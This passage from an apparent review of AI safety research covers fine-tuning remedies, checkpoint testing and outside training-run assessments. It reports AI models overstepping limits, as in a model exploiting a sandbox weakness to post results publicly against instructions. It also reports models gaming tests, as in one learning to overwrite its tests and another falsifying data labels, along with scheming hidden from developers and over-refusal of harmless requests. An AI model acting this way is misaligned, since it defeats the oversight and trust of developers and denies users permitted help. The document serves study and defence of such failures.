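Adding more examples also made the model refuse more harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). A developer deciding how many to add therefore has to measure both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests.

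### Merging the old and new models

Model merging needs no safety data at all. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned a model and then took a weighted average of its old and new weights:

merged = (1 − λ) × old + λ × new

λ is the share given to the fine-tuned model. Suppose the safety loss and the task loss are both quadratic in λ, with the safety loss lowest at the original model and the task loss lowest at the fine-tuned one. Then the damage to safety is proportional to λ², and the task improvement still missing is proportional to (1 − λ)². Setting λ = 1/2 therefore causes a quarter of the damage and keeps three-quarters of the improvement.

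Merging worked best for Llama 3 8B trained on medical conversations. The training raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 1.2% to 38.9%, and merging reduced it to 4.1%. The score for medical answers barely changed with merging (0.571 before, 0.574 after) and stayed above the 0.524 measured before fine-tuning. After training on reasoning problems, merging only about halved the share of harmful requests answered, from 12.4% to 6.4%.

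The merging method also matters. Two more elaborate methods left the medical model answering more than 23% of harmful requests, probably in part because Farn and colleagues chose λ by task performance alone. A developer could also test for safety when choosing λ. The experiments covered only harmless data and models with up to 9 billion parameters.

### Steering an agent with its opening words

Hahm and colleagues developed a remedy that can be applied to agents after training. They wanted openings for the agent's responses that would block fewer harmless tasks than "I can't", so they had a language model write 100 candidates over 20 rounds. They scored each opening by how many harmful tasks the agent refused plus how many harmless ones it completed, and used the best openings to guide the next round.

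On average, the resulting prefixes raised the refusal rate on harmful tasks by 68.3 percentage points for web agents and 44.6 for coding agents, while reducing performance on ordinary tasks by only 1.8%. Hahm and colleagues could not write the start of a commercial model's answer, so for those models they added the text to the end of the user's prompt.

The prefix doesn't repair the weights, so anyone who runs the model without it still gets the weakened safety behaviour. It may also fail in agents that search before answering, since Yang and colleagues' agents searched for harmful material even after an opening refusal.

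### Rewarding good behaviour

Developers can also train directly for the character they want. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI added a small amount of such training to an otherwise standard reinforcement learning mix. It used invented but realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. For example, a user might press the model to overstate a scientific conclusion.

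The model trained with the extra data did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a model that had received the same amount of reinforcement learning without it. The benchmarks included tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful actions by agents. Training only on health conversations improved behaviour in unrelated areas, and training without any health or science conversations improved answers about health. Harmful instructions also had less effect on the model trained with the extra data, while helpful ones worked about as well as before.

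This is encouraging evidence that good behaviour can spread in the way bad behaviour does. The evidence that the improvement survives later training is weaker. The trained model resisted harmful fine-tuning better than the comparison model, but in this test the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might explain some or all of the difference. The benchmarks also don't show why the model behaves better, because a reward-seeking model that had learned that graders reward honesty might improve on many of them too.

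### Testing checkpoints during training

None of these remedies is reliable enough to use without checking the result. In checkpoint testing, the developer saves the model at regular intervals and gives every saved copy the same tests. The tests need prompts and graders that play no part in training, so that the model can't learn to exploit them directly. The developer then plots the results alongside the training reward:

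| If the training reward rises while... | The likely problem is... |
|---|---|
| an independent grader's scores stay flat or fall | Reward hacking |
| scores on older abilities fall | Catastrophic forgetting |
| refusals of harmful requests fall | Safety erosion |
| refusals of harmless requests rise | An overcorrection for safety |

Testing a model throughout training can show when a failure began, which helps a developer find the cause and decide which checkpoint to return to. Guo and colleagues' models lost most of their refusals in 25 steps, and Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite its tests in about 80 to 100. A single test at the end would have detected both failures but not when they began. One poor result is not always a reason to stop training, though, because Palit and colleagues found that some forgotten facts return as training continues.

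The number of test prompts matters too. If refusals fall from 95% to 90%, a test with 200 prompts can barely distinguish the change from chance, but one with 1,000 can easily. Rare failures need far more tests, and a developer needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example of a cheat that occurs once in a thousand runs.

Fixed tests can also miss new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. In limited internal use, the model sometimes got around restrictions, which the existing tests had not caught. It once spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post results on a public site, although it had been told to post them only in an internal channel.

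OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It also found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations with new monitoring, the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones. The company then restored limited access.

### Should outsiders assess training runs?

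Outside evaluators usually see a model only near the end of training, and sometimes only briefly. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for three days before its release and summarises the results in *A Science of Scheming*. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it mentioned in 41% to 51% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

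Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should examine the training itself. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides them from its developers. A final model could conceal this if it schemed only when it was unlikely to be caught and nobody could interpret its reasoning, but an earlier checkpoint might still reveal it. Apollo is very uncertain whether this would happen, but considers it likely enough to justify preparing now.

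It proposes three kinds of access:

- **Checkpoint tests:** Outsiders test intermediate versions of the model, or the developer runs the outsiders' tests and returns the results.
- **Data inspections:** Outsiders examine the fine-tuning data, training environments, graders and the model's attempts.
- **Process reviews:** The developer shares a record of what went wrong during training and how it responded.

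Process reviews address a weakness in checkpoint testing. If a developer changes the training every time a test result looks bad, the training is gradually optimised to pass the tests, even if the model never trains on them. A good final result may then mean only that the developer kept making changes until the tests stopped detecting problems.

One objection to assessments is their cost, particularly if they delay a release. Apollo replies that outsiders could work while training continues, whereas tests of the final model have to wait until the end. This could reduce the delay but would do less about the expense, since the developer's staff would still have to prepare data and answer questions.

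Secrecy is harder to deal with. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer could keep it on its own computers and limit how much leaves them. But an important detail of a training method may fit in a sentence, which an assessor can remember after reading it. To protect such details, Apollo Research relies on confidentiality agreements like those that financial auditors sign. It also suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

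Apollo Research plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has a stake in the idea. It concedes that developers are better placed than outsiders to find reward hacking that holds back a model's abilities, and have good commercial reasons to do so. The case for outside assessors is therefore stronger for problems that don't make a product less useful, such as reward-seeking. In the autumn of 2026, Apollo went further and proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies, with deep and lasting access.
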